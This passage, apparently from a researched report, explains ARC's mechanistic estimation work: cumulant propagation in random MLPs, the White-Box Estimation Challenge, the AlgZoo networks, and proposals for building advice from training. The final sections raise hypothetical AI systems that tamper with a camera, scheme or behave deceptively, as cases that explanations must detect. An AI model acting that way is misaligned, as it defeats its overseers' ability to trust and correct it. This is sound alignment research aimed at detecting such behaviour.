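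Given *n* dimensions and enough time for *N* runs, ARC's algorithm keeps polynomials up to the highest degree *d* for which *nᵈ* is at most *N*. For 100 dimensions and 10,000 runs, that means quadratics. Ordinary regression would find the best polynomial in time proportional to *N*², which is too slow to match sampling. Writing the polynomials in the Hermite basis reduces this to roughly *N*.

For other products, the approximation should keep whatever is most likely to affect the final average, which depends on the factors still to come. Hilton and colleagues know the distribution those factors come from, so they don't need to multiply them out. Let *f* be the product of the remaining factors, treated as a vector with one entry for each possible input. The researchers find the eigenvectors of the matrix 𝔼[*f f*ᵀ] and keep only the part of the current product that lies along those with the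 largest eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue they leave out limits the error.

For half-spaces and 3-SAT, the algorithms roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. They are further behind on permanents of matrices with random entries of 0 and 1. ARC had earlier listed permanents with entries of +1 and −1 among the problems it had solved, but these turned out to be trivial. The *n*! products summed in such a permanent are uncorrelated and have expected value zero, so guessing that their average is zero gives a mean squared error of 1/*n*!, while sampling *N* products gives an error of about 1/*N*. For a 20 × 20 matrix, sampling would need more than 2 × 10¹⁸ products to do better than the guess.

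The details are in internal notes that ARC released because a paper might take some time. Hilton has also described an experiment on half-spaces in which the mechanistic error fell slightly faster than the sampling error as the budget grew. But the comparison counted one polynomial term as equal to one sample, although a term takes more compute, so it is evidence that the mechanistic method scales better, not that it is more accurate at a particular budget.

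The methods also depend on symmetry. ARC has no general solution for half-spaces whose vectors come from a Gaussian distribution that favors some directions. However, an alternative algorithm for 3-SAT extends to some products whose coefficients can have any size if their signs are random, which is a small step from the average case toward the worst case.

### Is sampling the right standard?

Plain sampling is a natural minimum standard because it requires no understanding of the system. If an estimator reads all of a network's weights and still does worse, it has missed something that affects the average.

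Importance sampling, another black-box method, did much better than plain sampling in the 2024 experiments, and Hilton says the strongest forms of the conjecture have to cover every sampling method. This stronger version nearly follows from the ordinary one. We can treat a whole importance-sampling procedure as the system *M*, with its random choices as the input *x*. Its average output is the quantity of interest, so the principle implies that some mechanistic estimator matches the procedure in the same time.

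In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) makes the bolder conjecture that on every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with computation than those from the best empirical method. He expects that a good explanation of a chess program would let an estimator predict how often the program wins from a given position with less computation than playing out the games. Nobody has done this, and Christiano thinks it would be about as hard as explaining a language model.

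For rare events, the standard can be too low. With a failure rate of one in a billion and a budget of a million runs, sampling has a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹⁵, while always guessing zero has one of 10⁻¹⁸, a thousand times smaller. This useless guess fails the principle only because the principle has to hold for every budget, and sampling is more accurate than the guess beyond a billion runs. To detect the failure with a realistic budget, ARC needs an estimator that does far better than the principle requires.

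### What would count against the principle

A counterexample to the worst-case version would be a network whose average output is easy to measure by sampling, but for which no advice of about the network's size lets a mechanistic estimator match sampling. As with the no-coincidence conjecture, obfuscation alone wouldn't produce a counterexample, because the advice could reveal what was hidden, so the network would need a bias with no usable explanation.

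Such an example would be hard to recognize. If an estimator does worse than sampling after reading the advice, ARC concludes that the advice left out some of the structure, and nobody can try every possible piece of advice. The advice can also make claims the estimator can't check, such as that someone selected *θ* for its unusual average output, and ARC would have the estimator trust them. If the advice had to be checkable, the estimator might need more time by a factor equal to the length of *θ* in bits.

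The average-case version is easier to test because the estimator gets no advice, so bad advice can't explain a failure. It is still very demanding if the random instance is a computer program. Every program has some chance of being drawn, so for the average error to keep falling as the budget grows, the estimator must eventually get every program right, and it must search for each program's structure without advice.

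Continued failure to match sampling on simpler families would be evidence against the principle. One such family to examine is the permanents of random matrices with entries of 0 and 1, where ARC's method still does worse than sampling. But even repeated failures wouldn't refute the principle, because without a definition of "mechanistic" nobody can prove that no mechanistic estimator would work.

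## Cumulant propagation in random networks

In May 2026 ARC published its first large result on beating sampling. Wu and colleagues estimate the average output of a wide MLP with random weights without running it on any inputs. On many such networks, their estimates are far more accurate than sampling with the same amount of arithmetic.

The weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/*n*, where *n* is the width, and each input is a list of *n* independent standard Gaussians. The ReLU halves the average square of a signal, and the factor of 2 in the variance offsets this, so signals stay about the same size from layer to layer.

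The algorithm uses the weights of one particular network to estimate that network's average output. Most theory of random networks averages over the weights instead, which would be useless here because the result is always zero: any set of weights in the last matrix is as likely as its negative. A single network's average output usually isn't zero, and it depends on all of the network's weights.

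### From one layer to the next

The algorithm describes each layer's values by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. All higher cumulants of a Gaussian distribution are zero, so an algorithm that stops at second order treats every layer as Gaussian. Each higher order adds a correction.

The input is exactly Gaussian, with means of 0, variances of 1 and no correlations. Matrix multiplication is the easy step. If a layer's values have means *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ*, multiplying them by the matrix *W* gives means *Wμ* and covariance matrix *WΣW*ᵀ. This is exact, and the higher cumulants follow a similar rule.

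The ReLU is harder. Take one neuron whose input *z* is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average output is

𝔼[ReLU(*z*)] = ∫₀^∞ *z* · e^(−*z*²/2)/√(2π) d*z* = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40.

The average square of the output is ½, so its variance is ½ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.34. A similar calculation works for any mean and variance. In the first hidden layer, the input to every ReLU is Gaussian, so the algorithm is exact for networks with one hidden layer.

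ReLU outputs are not Gaussian, since about half are exactly zero. But each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of *n* of these outputs, and by the central limit theorem this sum is close to Gaussian when *n* is large. The third cumulant measures skew, the most basic way the sum can differ from a Gaussian, where one tail is longer than the other.

To see the effect of skew, suppose a neuron's input has mean 1 and variance 1. If the input were Gaussian, the average output would be 1.083. If it also has a third cumulant *κ*₃, the first correction for variance 1 is

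−(*κ*₃/6) · *μ* · e^(−*μ*²/2)/√(2π).

With *μ* = 1 and *κ*₃ = 0.5, the correction is −0.020, which lowers the estimate to 1.063. A shifted gamma distribution with the same mean, variance and skew has a true average of 1.062, so the correction removes over 90% of the error. Positive skew lowers the average because it thins the lower tail, leaving fewer large negative values for the ReLU to replace with zero. For a neuron with mean 0, the correction is zero, and a small skew leaves the average at about 0.40.

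### Pairs of neurons and single neurons

The next matrix multiplication also needs the covariance between every two neurons after the ReLU. For two standard Gaussian inputs with correlation *ρ*, this covariance is

*ρ*/4 + *ρ*²/(4π) + *ρ*⁴/(48π) + …

In a network of width 256, two neurons typically have a correlation of around 1/√256, or 1/16. The first term is then 0.0156 and the second adds only 0.0003, so the algorithm can drop every term after the first.

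But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, so the first term gives a variance of 0.25 instead of the true 0.34. Widening the network doesn't reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the variances exactly and use the short series only for pairs of different neurons. Higher cumulants have the same problem whenever a neuron appears in them more than once, and they need similar special treatment.

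When the highest order tracked is odd, the algorithm also keeps one number that summarizes the order above it. For example, the version that tracks only means also keeps the average variance, because the average output of a ReLU depends on the variance of its input.

Wu and colleagues tested a version without these two adjustments. Its error no longer fell as the network got wider, and it performed worse than sampling. Christiano and colleagues had described the basic idea of cumulant propagation in 2022, and other researchers had already applied versions that stop at covariances to neural networks. The Alignment Research Center says it found the details that made the method accurate only because it was trying to outperform sampling.

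### What the theorem guarantees

Let *K* be the highest order of cumulant that the algorithm tracks, and let *n* be the network's width. For a fixed depth, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*nᴷ*, but a higher *K* also requires more computation. The third-order cumulants form an *n* × *n* × *n* table with one entry for each triple of neurons. At width 256, the table has about 16.8 million entries, and multiplying it by the weights in the obvious way takes about *n*⁴ operations.

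A "factorized" version avoids storing the full table. Each ReLU layer adds some skew that the algorithm can store as a few *n* × *n* matrices and carry forward through the later layers. This reduces the computation to about *n*³ operations. However, the algorithm must carry each earlier layer's contribution separately, so the number of operations also grows with the square of the number of hidden layers, *L*.

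| *K* | Added at this order | Squared error shrinks like | Main term in the cost for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means and the average variance | 1/*n* | 4*n*²*L* |
| 2 | Covariances | 1/*n*² | 7*n*³*L* |
| 3 | Third cumulants, factorized | 1/*n*³ | 30*n*³*L*² |
| 4 | Fourth cumulants, factorized | 1/*n*⁴ | 24*n*⁴*L*² |

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. Running the network once takes about 2*n*²*L* FLOPs. The simplest version therefore uses about as many FLOPs as two runs, but its error shrinks with width as if it had used a number of runs proportional to *n*.

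Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of O(*ε*²) in time

O(*n*/*ε*²), compared with O(*n*²/*ε*²) for sampling.

O omits constant factors. Sampling needs about 1/*ε*² runs of about *n*² operations each, so the algorithm is faster by a factor of *n*.

The theorem requires the target *ε*² to be at most about 1/*n*², which at width 256 is the accuracy that sampling reaches with roughly 65,000 runs. For less demanding targets, the paper guarantees only that the algorithm matches sampling. This is because the accuracy improves in steps, one for each value of *K*. If the target is slightly beyond what *K* = 1 can reach, the algorithm has to use *K* = 2, which takes *n* times as much computation and can cancel the whole advantage. From *K* = 3 onward, the factorized version saves another factor of *n*, which is enough to keep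 the algorithm ahead of sampling even for targets that fall between steps.

The target also can't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n* as the network gets wider. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case where the network is fixed and the required accuracy keeps increasing. The matching sampling principle would require a mechanistic method to match sampling in that case too, but whether one can is an open problem.

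The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, because the proof assumes that the activation function *φ* is a polynomial. Wu and colleagues expect the theorem to extend to other activation functions, and they used ReLUs for their main experiments.

### Measurements at width 256

A theorem about very wide networks doesn't establish how wide a network must be for the result to apply, so Wu and colleagues tested networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. They averaged the errors over five random networks of each shape, and estimated the true averages by running each network on about 17 billion random inputs.

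At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the FLOPs. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. The results were similar for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh.

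The factorized versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers, and by a factor of 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimate worse.

Counting FLOPs also makes the algorithm look somewhat better than it does when measured by running time on a GPU. By running time, it still won with two hidden layers, but its advantage was generally smaller, and the Alignment Research Center says that it often lost. Most of the time went into a small share of the operations that ran slowly in Python. The code also repeats calculations that a specialized program could skip, because the cumulant of neurons 1, 2 and 3 is the same in any order. Wu and colleagues leave these repeats out of their FLOP counts, so the counts are for a program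 that nobody has written yet. They expect better code to close most of the gap, which is plausible for a problem of implementation, but they haven't shown it.

### Rare outputs and training

To test the algorithm on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, and estimated how often it returns 1. They compared the third-order algorithm with 5,695 sampling runs, which used a similar number of FLOPs in total.

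Sampling is useless here for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700, but the algorithm's relative error stayed under 30% down to about 1 in 570,000. It beat every alternative down to about 1 in 57 million. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

Much of the improvement came from accounting for skew. One alternative, like GLD in the 2024 experiments, fitted a Gaussian to sampled values, in this case those of the final input. Wu and colleagues found that it did about as well as cumulant propagation without third cumulants, so most of its error came from ignoring skew. Another alternative also estimated the skew from samples, and did better than the Gaussian but worse than calculating the skew from the weights.

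This is a much better result than ARC's methods achieved on small language models in 2024, but the event is much simpler. It happens when a single sum is unusually large, and a few cumulants describe the tail of such a sum fairly well. A random network has nothing like the learned mechanism that recognizes the year in the 2032 example. A failure rate of one in a billion would also be well below the range where the algorithm was useful at this budget.

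Wu and colleagues also tried training a network on the estimates. They used distillation, in which a student network learns to copy the outputs of a teacher network. The teacher was a random network of width 16 and the student had width 8, both with four hidden layers.

If *A* is an output of the teacher and *B* is the matching output of the student, the loss is the average of (*A* − *B*)², which equals

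(𝔼[*A*] − 𝔼[*B*])² + Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

They computed all of these terms at once by treating the two networks as one larger network that receives the same input twice, and propagating its means and covariances. They then adjusted the student's weights by gradient descent for 256 steps. For comparison, they trained another student in the ordinary way, with 36 random inputs per step so that each step took about the same amount of compute.

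The student learned from the estimates without any sample inputs, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. One possible reason is that the algorithm's guarantees apply only to random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as it learns. Another is that sampling errors differ from step to step and partly cancel, while errors in the estimate can push the weights the same way every time. The networks were also very narrow, and cumulant propagation works worst in narrow networks.

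### An open contest

ARC and AIcrowd have since set up the White-Box Estimation Challenge, in which outsiders try to do better. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer, using any method, including sampling. The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the FLOP budget used, with fractions below a tenth counted as a tenth. Lower scores are better. AIcrowd decides the prizes by rerunning the final entries on unseen networks.

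In its announcement, ARC acknowledged that its methods "break down as the depth grows" but was very confident that someone could improve them. It strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic and to use no sampling.

The contest has had three rounds, with networks of different shapes. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), Phase 1 used networks four times as deep as those in the warm-up round and raised the budget to match. In every round, the budget is enough to run the network about 65,000 times.

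| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Depth ÷ width | FLOP budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

The best entries in the warm-up round appear to have been variants of ARC's third-order algorithm, combined with small learned networks that adjusted its estimates.

### Phase 1: sampling wins on deep networks

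AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling". *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the entrants' write-ups, reaches the same conclusion about the published methods. The details come from the entrants, who measured most of their own results.

The successful entries chose their sample inputs deliberately instead of drawing them at random. These networks have no bias terms, so doubling the input doubles the output. An entrant can therefore calculate the effect of the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Several teams replaced random directions with a fixed set of 66,048, called a Kerdock design, which covers all directions very evenly. The set includes the opposite of each of its directions, so many of the errors cancel.

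*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports that a contest entry using this kind of design scored 4.2 times better than the contest's Monte Carlo reference. Its error was 2.7 times lower, and the rest of the gain came from using less computation. Fixing the directions in advance doesn't make the method mechanistic in ARC's sense.

Cumulant methods did badly because their errors build up. According to the census, one entrant found that errors in the estimated means pass from layer to layer without growing or shrinking, so each layer adds its own error to those before it. The same entrant found that the gain from ARC's third-order algorithm fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32 layers, where the algorithm was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

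A later update to the survey, jamesrahenry's *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), describes the best attempt to fix this. Team Puffi kept the third-order algorithm but added a low-compute approximation of the fourth cumulants, calculated from a few patterns in the covariances. On 30 new networks, its error was 77% lower than the third-order algorithm's and 48% lower than the full fourth-order algorithm's, but still about eight times that of sampling with a Kerdock design.

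The two approaches can also be combined. Team Puffi's best entry ran a Kerdock design through the network, compared the sampled averages at the ninth layer with a cumulant-based estimate for that layer, and used the difference to correct the final answer. By the team's own measurement, this lowered the error by 18%.

Entrants may have found better methods than the published ones. Prizes for the best score gave them a reason to keep their methods secret, and most high-scoring entries came without an explanation. AIcrowd also removed two entries from the top of the public leaderboard after a final rescore. Those entries had lower errors than any published technique could explain, and jamesrahenry notes that the removal didn't reveal how they worked.

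Phase 1 is evidence against any claim that existing mechanistic methods beat sampling on random MLPs in general. It doesn't refute ARC's expectation, which was about the best possible algorithm rather than the best one entrants could find in a couple of months.

### Phase 2: cumulants win on wide ones

AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to make cumulant methods more competitive. A win for these methods in this round is therefore less impressive than it would be on networks chosen without them in mind. But the organizers thought 16 layers would still be deep enough to be challenging.

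The most detailed account is *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, an entrant ranked around tenth in September. It reports a score about 200 times better than plain sampling, with roughly 56 times less error and a quarter of the budget. This is the entrant's own figure for one set of public networks, and a structured design would probably narrow the gap somewhat.

ARC's published algorithm could not have achieved this, because at this size the third-order version would need 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo reduced the computation by rearranging it to use fewer large matrix multiplications and by compressing the skew from the earliest layers. Discarding the older contributions and keeping only the four most recent made the error nearly 50 times as large.

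When 504aldo set the skew of every neuron to zero in the last layer alone, the error became ten times as large. Adding an approximation of the fourth cumulants, calculated from the covariances with one number per layer, roughly halved the error. Another entrant questioned the evidence for this approximation. The two had measured different quantities, but 504aldo corrected part of the write-up in response.

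A method that uses those numbers may not count as mechanistic. 504aldo fitted them to eight public networks, and the method relies on them working for others. On a strict reading of ARC's rule, this is an inference from seen cases to unseen ones, though the cases are networks rather than inputs. ARC offers a separate $20,000 prize for the entry that most advances its research on mechanistic estimation, partly because a good score alone doesn't show that an algorithm is useful to the program.

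ARC also wanted to find out how far language models could get on a problem with a clear score. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote all of 504aldo's code, while 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments. Other entrants describe working in a similar way.

Neither phase has official results yet. AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries when it opened Phase 2, which has a deadline of 17 October 2026. According to one entrant's post, the winners will be announced on 15 November. Several leading entries were more accurate than 504aldo's and used less compute, and 504aldo doesn't know how they work. It is therefore too early to say whether a mechanistic method will win.

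### What width and depth do

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the algorithm's squared error, as a fraction of the variance of the output, is at most

*c*ₖ · (*L*/*n*)ᴷ,

where *c*ₖ is a constant that depends only on *K*. Their measurements at width 256 roughly agree with this. If the conjecture is right, doubling the width makes the bound for the third-order algorithm eight times smaller, and doubling the depth makes it eight times larger. The error of sampling with *N* runs is 1/*N* on the same scale, whatever the network's shape.

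This roughly explains the contest results. The budget allows about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling has an error of about 0.000015. If we ignore its unknown constant, the third-order formula gives an error of 0.002 for the Phase 1 shape, far worse than sampling. It gives 0.00003 for the warm-up shape, about the same as sampling, and 0.000004 for Phase 2, which is better. The constant could shift all three figures, but their ranking matches what entrants found.

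In the discussion of Phase 1, jamesrahenry tested width and depth more directly by comparing a simple analytic method with plain sampling on a grid of network shapes. With 12 layers, the analytic method was more accurate at every width. Sampling overtook it before 24 layers at width 64, but not until at least 48 layers at width 1,024. The two were about equal at the Phase 1 shape, but sampling used only about 512 runs at that width. With the contest's 65,000 runs, sampling's error would be more than a hundred times smaller, while the analytic method cannot use the extra computation.

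Depth alone may not explain why cumulant methods don't work on large language models. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, a depth-to-width ratio of 1/128, which is more favorable than in any round of the contest. However, the formula doesn't apply to GPT-3, because its architecture is different and its weights are trained.

Depth is a more serious problem for the matching sampling principle, which is supposed to hold for networks of every shape. No one yet knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on random MLPs whose depth grows in proportion to their width. Wu and colleagues believe it is possible to develop a method whose error, like that of sampling, doesn't increase with depth. No entrant has published such a method.

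## From random networks to trained ones

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has an algorithm for random MLPs that treats each layer's values as roughly Gaussian, then corrects for the simplest departures from that. It ignores more intricate relations among neurons. This is safe in a wide random network, because the weights are unrelated to those relations and the relations' effects mostly cancel. ARC expects the algorithm to fail on trained networks because training adjusts the weights to use whatever relations reduce the loss, which can make particular high-order relations much more important.

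Suppose that *A*, *B* and *C* are three signals in a trained network, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and that *C* always equals *A* × *B*. Any two of them are independent, so their means and covariances are the same as for three unrelated signals. A neuron computes ReLU(*A* + *B* + *C* − 2), which is 1 when all three signals are +1 and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1/4, rather than the 1/8 it would be for unrelated signals, because *C* is +1 whenever *A* and *B* both are. An algorithm that stops at covariances treats the sum as Gaussian and estimates 0.11.

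Third cumulants would reveal this relation, but training could also produce a relation among ten signals, in which the tenth is the product of the other nine. Any nine of these signals are independent, so no cumulant below the tenth order would reveal it. A layer of width 256 has about 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten neurons, far too many to check, but an estimator could easily check one group if the advice specified which one.

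### Keeping advice up to date

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be an algorithm that takes good advice about a network and updates that advice to suit the new weights after each step of gradient descent.

The Alignment Research Center had stated this hope more formally in 2025, in a "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle. A random seed *s* fixes a network's initial weights and the order of its training data, and a training algorithm *T* turns *s* into trained weights. ARC conjectures that for every *T* there is an explaining algorithm *E* that takes at most a constant factor longer than *T* and turns the same seed into advice that lets a mechanistic estimator match sampling on average over seeds. If *E* took exactly as long as *T*, it would double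 the developer's training costs, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

The advice can't record everything that happened in training, because it can be at most a constant factor longer than the weights. For a trillion weights and 100,000 steps, a full record would hold 10¹⁷ numbers. The update therefore has to keep what matters about each step and discard the rest.

Nobody has written such an update rule for a realistic network. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on a two-layer MLP in which gradient descent trains the second layer, but the result was not ready for publication.

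### The AlgZoo networks

AlgZoo offers a more direct test, because its networks are trained but very small. *candle-mi 0.1.8*, a separate software library that can load them, lists four tasks: finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, finding the position of the median, calculating the median, and finding the longest cycle in a permutation. The networks for the last task are small transformers without MLP layers, and those for the other three are recurrent neural networks.

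An RNN reads a sequence one number at a time and keeps a short list of values, its hidden state, which it updates after each number *x*ₜ:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = ReLU(*W*ʰʰ *h*ₜ + *W*ʰⁱ *x*ₜ).

A third matrix turns the final state into one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. A network with *d* hidden neurons that reads *n* numbers has *d*(1 + *d* + *n*) parameters. ARC has spent the most time on the task of finding the position of the second-largest number. It wants to explain why the trained networks are so accurate at this when the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and it counts a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy as an explanation.

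| Numbers read | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Best hand-built network | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | Full |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less full |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (22 hidden neurons) | Partial |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. In ARC's hand-built network, the two hidden neurons end up holding ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₀) and ReLU(*x*₀ − *x*₁). Only one of these can be positive at a time, and the positive one shows which number is smaller.

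The trained network does nearly the same thing. The difference between its two scores always has the form *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive and depend on which of six wedges of the plane the input falls in. In four wedges, checking which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that every answer is right. The other two contain the line *x*₀ = *x*₁, and there the network is perfect only if the coefficients are equal. They differ by about one part in 2¹¹, which tilts the network's dividing line slightly away from the true one. About one in 13,000 inputs (one in 2π × 2¹¹) falls between the two lines, which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate that rate as closely.

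ARC also scored this explanation by surprise accounting. Checking the signs of all ten parameters, and whether four of them were above or below 1 in magnitude, takes 14 bits. The comparisons in the four easy wedges take another 4, and the near-equalities in the other two take 11 each, for a total of 40 bits with almost no surprise left over. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimization that training put into the network.

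This method amounts to checking every wedge, and the number of wedges grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For sequences of three numbers, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights. The resulting estimate performs about as well as sampling with the same compute, although ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network.

### The network with 432 parameters

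With ten numbers there are too many pieces to check, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognizable role. One neuron tracks the largest number seen before the latest one. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. A third holds the gap between the maximum so far and the latest number. The other two calculate the same gap with one recent number left out of the maximum. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC's hand-built network calculates all ten of the maxima that leave out one number.

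That accounts for five of the 16 hidden neurons. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and ARC hasn't matched most of the trained neurons to neurons in its hand-built network. The roles are also approximate, and the errors grow for the more complex neurons. So ARC knows a good deal about how the network works but can't use this knowledge to estimate the network's accuracy adequately.

ARC has challenged others to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network. A single estimate might be right by luck, so entrants should average the squared error over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, or better, over networks trained from different seeds. ARC would consider matching sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo models a major research breakthrough.

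Several outsiders have tried. One reported that setting all but the two largest numbers to zero raises accuracy to 100%, which suggests that interference from the other eight causes the mistakes. Another fitted the activity of several neurons with a simple formula. These are useful clues, but someone at ARC told one entrant that they would need to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

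In August 2026 Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He was presumably thinking of methods that could scale, since ARC had already explained the ten-parameter network by hand. A commenter then claimed to have calculated the larger network's accuracy exactly from its weights, getting 95.3019%, which agreed with sampling. The code is private and ARC has not publicly confirmed the claim. Agreement on a single network wouldn't meet the challenge, which is about error and compute across many networks.

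Even a complete success on AlgZoo would leave out much of what a language model learns. Matolcsi, who worked on these networks while at ARC, said he would be extremely impressed by one method that explained several networks doing different algorithmic tasks. But he worried that studying such tasks avoids the hardest question of how to treat facts that a model learned from data about the world.

### Advice as compression

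ARC's best guess is that advice should be a kind of compression. In one version, described in its post on random MLPs, the advice specifies a new distribution of weights that is more structured than the original and from which the trained weights could plausibly have been drawn at random.

For example, suppose training adds a strong pattern to a 256 × 256 matrix, where the amount added to each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column. The resulting matrix would be extremely unlikely under the original Gaussian distribution, and an estimator designed for that distribution could be badly wrong. But the matrix would be a typical draw from "this pattern plus Gaussian noise". Describing the pattern takes 512 numbers, compared with 65,536 for the whole matrix, and an estimator given those 512 numbers can handle the pattern directly and treat the rest as random. According to Winer,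 this kind of advice would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one, and ARC's successes so far have all been in the average case.

Sophistication is a general version of the same idea, because it also treats an object as a typical member of some class. But it ignores running time, which an estimator can't do, as the AlphaZero example showed. The Alignment Research Center's overview therefore suggests versions of the measure that count only programs that finish within a time limit. Winer admits these thoughts are half-baked.

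ARC has its own counterexample to the simple version. In it, a network applies a one-way function to some of its weights, and later layers use the result as if it were another set of weights. The result might contain a pattern that controls the network's behavior, while the original weights look completely random. Describing the weights as a typical draw from some simple distribution would then miss the pattern, and nobody could efficiently work backward from the pattern to the weights. The advice should instead compress the function's output. That would fix this example, but it raises the question of how an algorithm would identify which of a network's many internal quantities to compress.

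### Why ARC wants to watch training

In the worst case, cryptographic obfuscation could hide a finished network's structure from every efficient method. Winer proposes recording structure as training adds it. Whenever the model learns a new fact, it would also go into the advice. The fact might be scientific, such as that a compound improves refrigerators but damages the ozone layer, or it might be a rule of thumb about which moves to consider in a Go position. If a model's harmful plan depended on something no human knew, the estimate of catastrophic risk could still take it into account.

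Some people have asked whether this amounts to training a second model that is honest by construction, which Winer thinks is very loosely correct. He also sees a connection with compression that ARC doesn't fully understand. A short program that generates a network describes one process that could have produced it, and the training run is the process that actually did. So a good record of training and a good compression of the weights may be nearly the same thing.

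A practical problem for the plan is that a company that builds its new model on top of an old one may have no suitable record of how the old one was trained. Matolcsi had the impression that ARC accepted this could make the plan fail, unless the company agreed to train a new model from scratch. He also pointed out that most training compute probably still goes into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token. The explanation would have to start there and be general enough to be adapted later to any behavior of interest.

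### Can a search find the explanation?

A record of training helps only if some algorithm can turn it into advice with an acceptable amount of computation. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center said in 2022 that it had no simple intuitive story for why this should be possible, and called this problem a natural candidate for the main technical risk. Its case for optimism was that a formal definition of an explanation and a way to check one would make finding explanations a well-posed search problem. An algorithm could score any candidate and try to improve it, as gradient descent does with models.

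The post argues that such a search could keep pace with training. Suppose training worked by trying random changes to the weights until one reduced the loss, and each useful change took 20 bits to specify. Finding one would take about a million tries. If the matching change to the explanation also took at most 20 bits, finding it would take no more tries. After 1,000 steps, the explanation would contain up to 20,000 bits of changes. A blind search given only the finished network could never find them. Gradient descent is a different kind of search, and the post says only that extending the argument to it is very plausible.

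ARC also thought that failure might reveal a deeper problem. Protecting the diamond in the SmartVault requires distinguishing actions that keep it safe from actions that merely tamper with the camera. If no efficient algorithm could learn this distinction, even from correctly labeled examples, then ELK would be hopeless too, because in a sense the AI wouldn't know it was tampering. ARC hadn't settled whether an algorithm can always learn the distinction, but suspected that an argument that one can would probably also show that a search can find explanations.

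In April 2025, Matolcsi published an objection about what the search should look for. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and there is nothing more to explain within the network. He called such facts empirical regularities. But if "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" also counted as an empirical regularity, the explanation would be worthless for safety, so there has to be a way to distinguish the two cases.

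Rather than draw a sharp line, ARC planned at the time to give the search a limited compute budget and an objective that rewarded it for explaining what was important. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could design such an objective. For example, a model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An objective that rewarded deeper explanations might lead the search to try to rediscover Newton's theory. That could take far more compute than training the model did, and the budget might run out before the search reached any scheming. He also considered starting from a catastrophe detector and working backward to the parts of the model that affect it, but knew of no actual plan for doing this.

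Another difficulty is that many ordinary explanations refer to goals. You expect food on a shop's shelves because the staff are competent and it's their job to put it there, even if you don't know where they buy it. A similar explanation for the SmartVault would be "the AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond", but that is equally true of an AI that guards the diamond and one that tampers with the camera. Matolcsi never found out which explanations of this kind ARC would accept.

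A defender of the program replied that gradient descent already solves a similar problem. Nobody tells it which facts to memorize, such as the name "Obama", and which to derive from something more general, such as that apples and pears fall. It only reduces the loss, and the resulting model makes these tradeoffs well. A parallel objective for explanations would take as basic whatever the model does. A deceptive model behaves well because of its reasoning about its situation, so the explanation would have to include that reasoning.

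Matolcsi wasn't persuaded. He sees why a preference for simple models, combined with data, leads to models that perform well. But the explanation has to account for scheming reliably, even where that makes nothing simpler and doesn't affect performance, while leaving out countless other details that don't affect performance either. The analogy shows that an optimizer can divide its capacity sensibly without explicit rules, but it doesn't supply an objective that would make the optimizer divide it the way safety requires.

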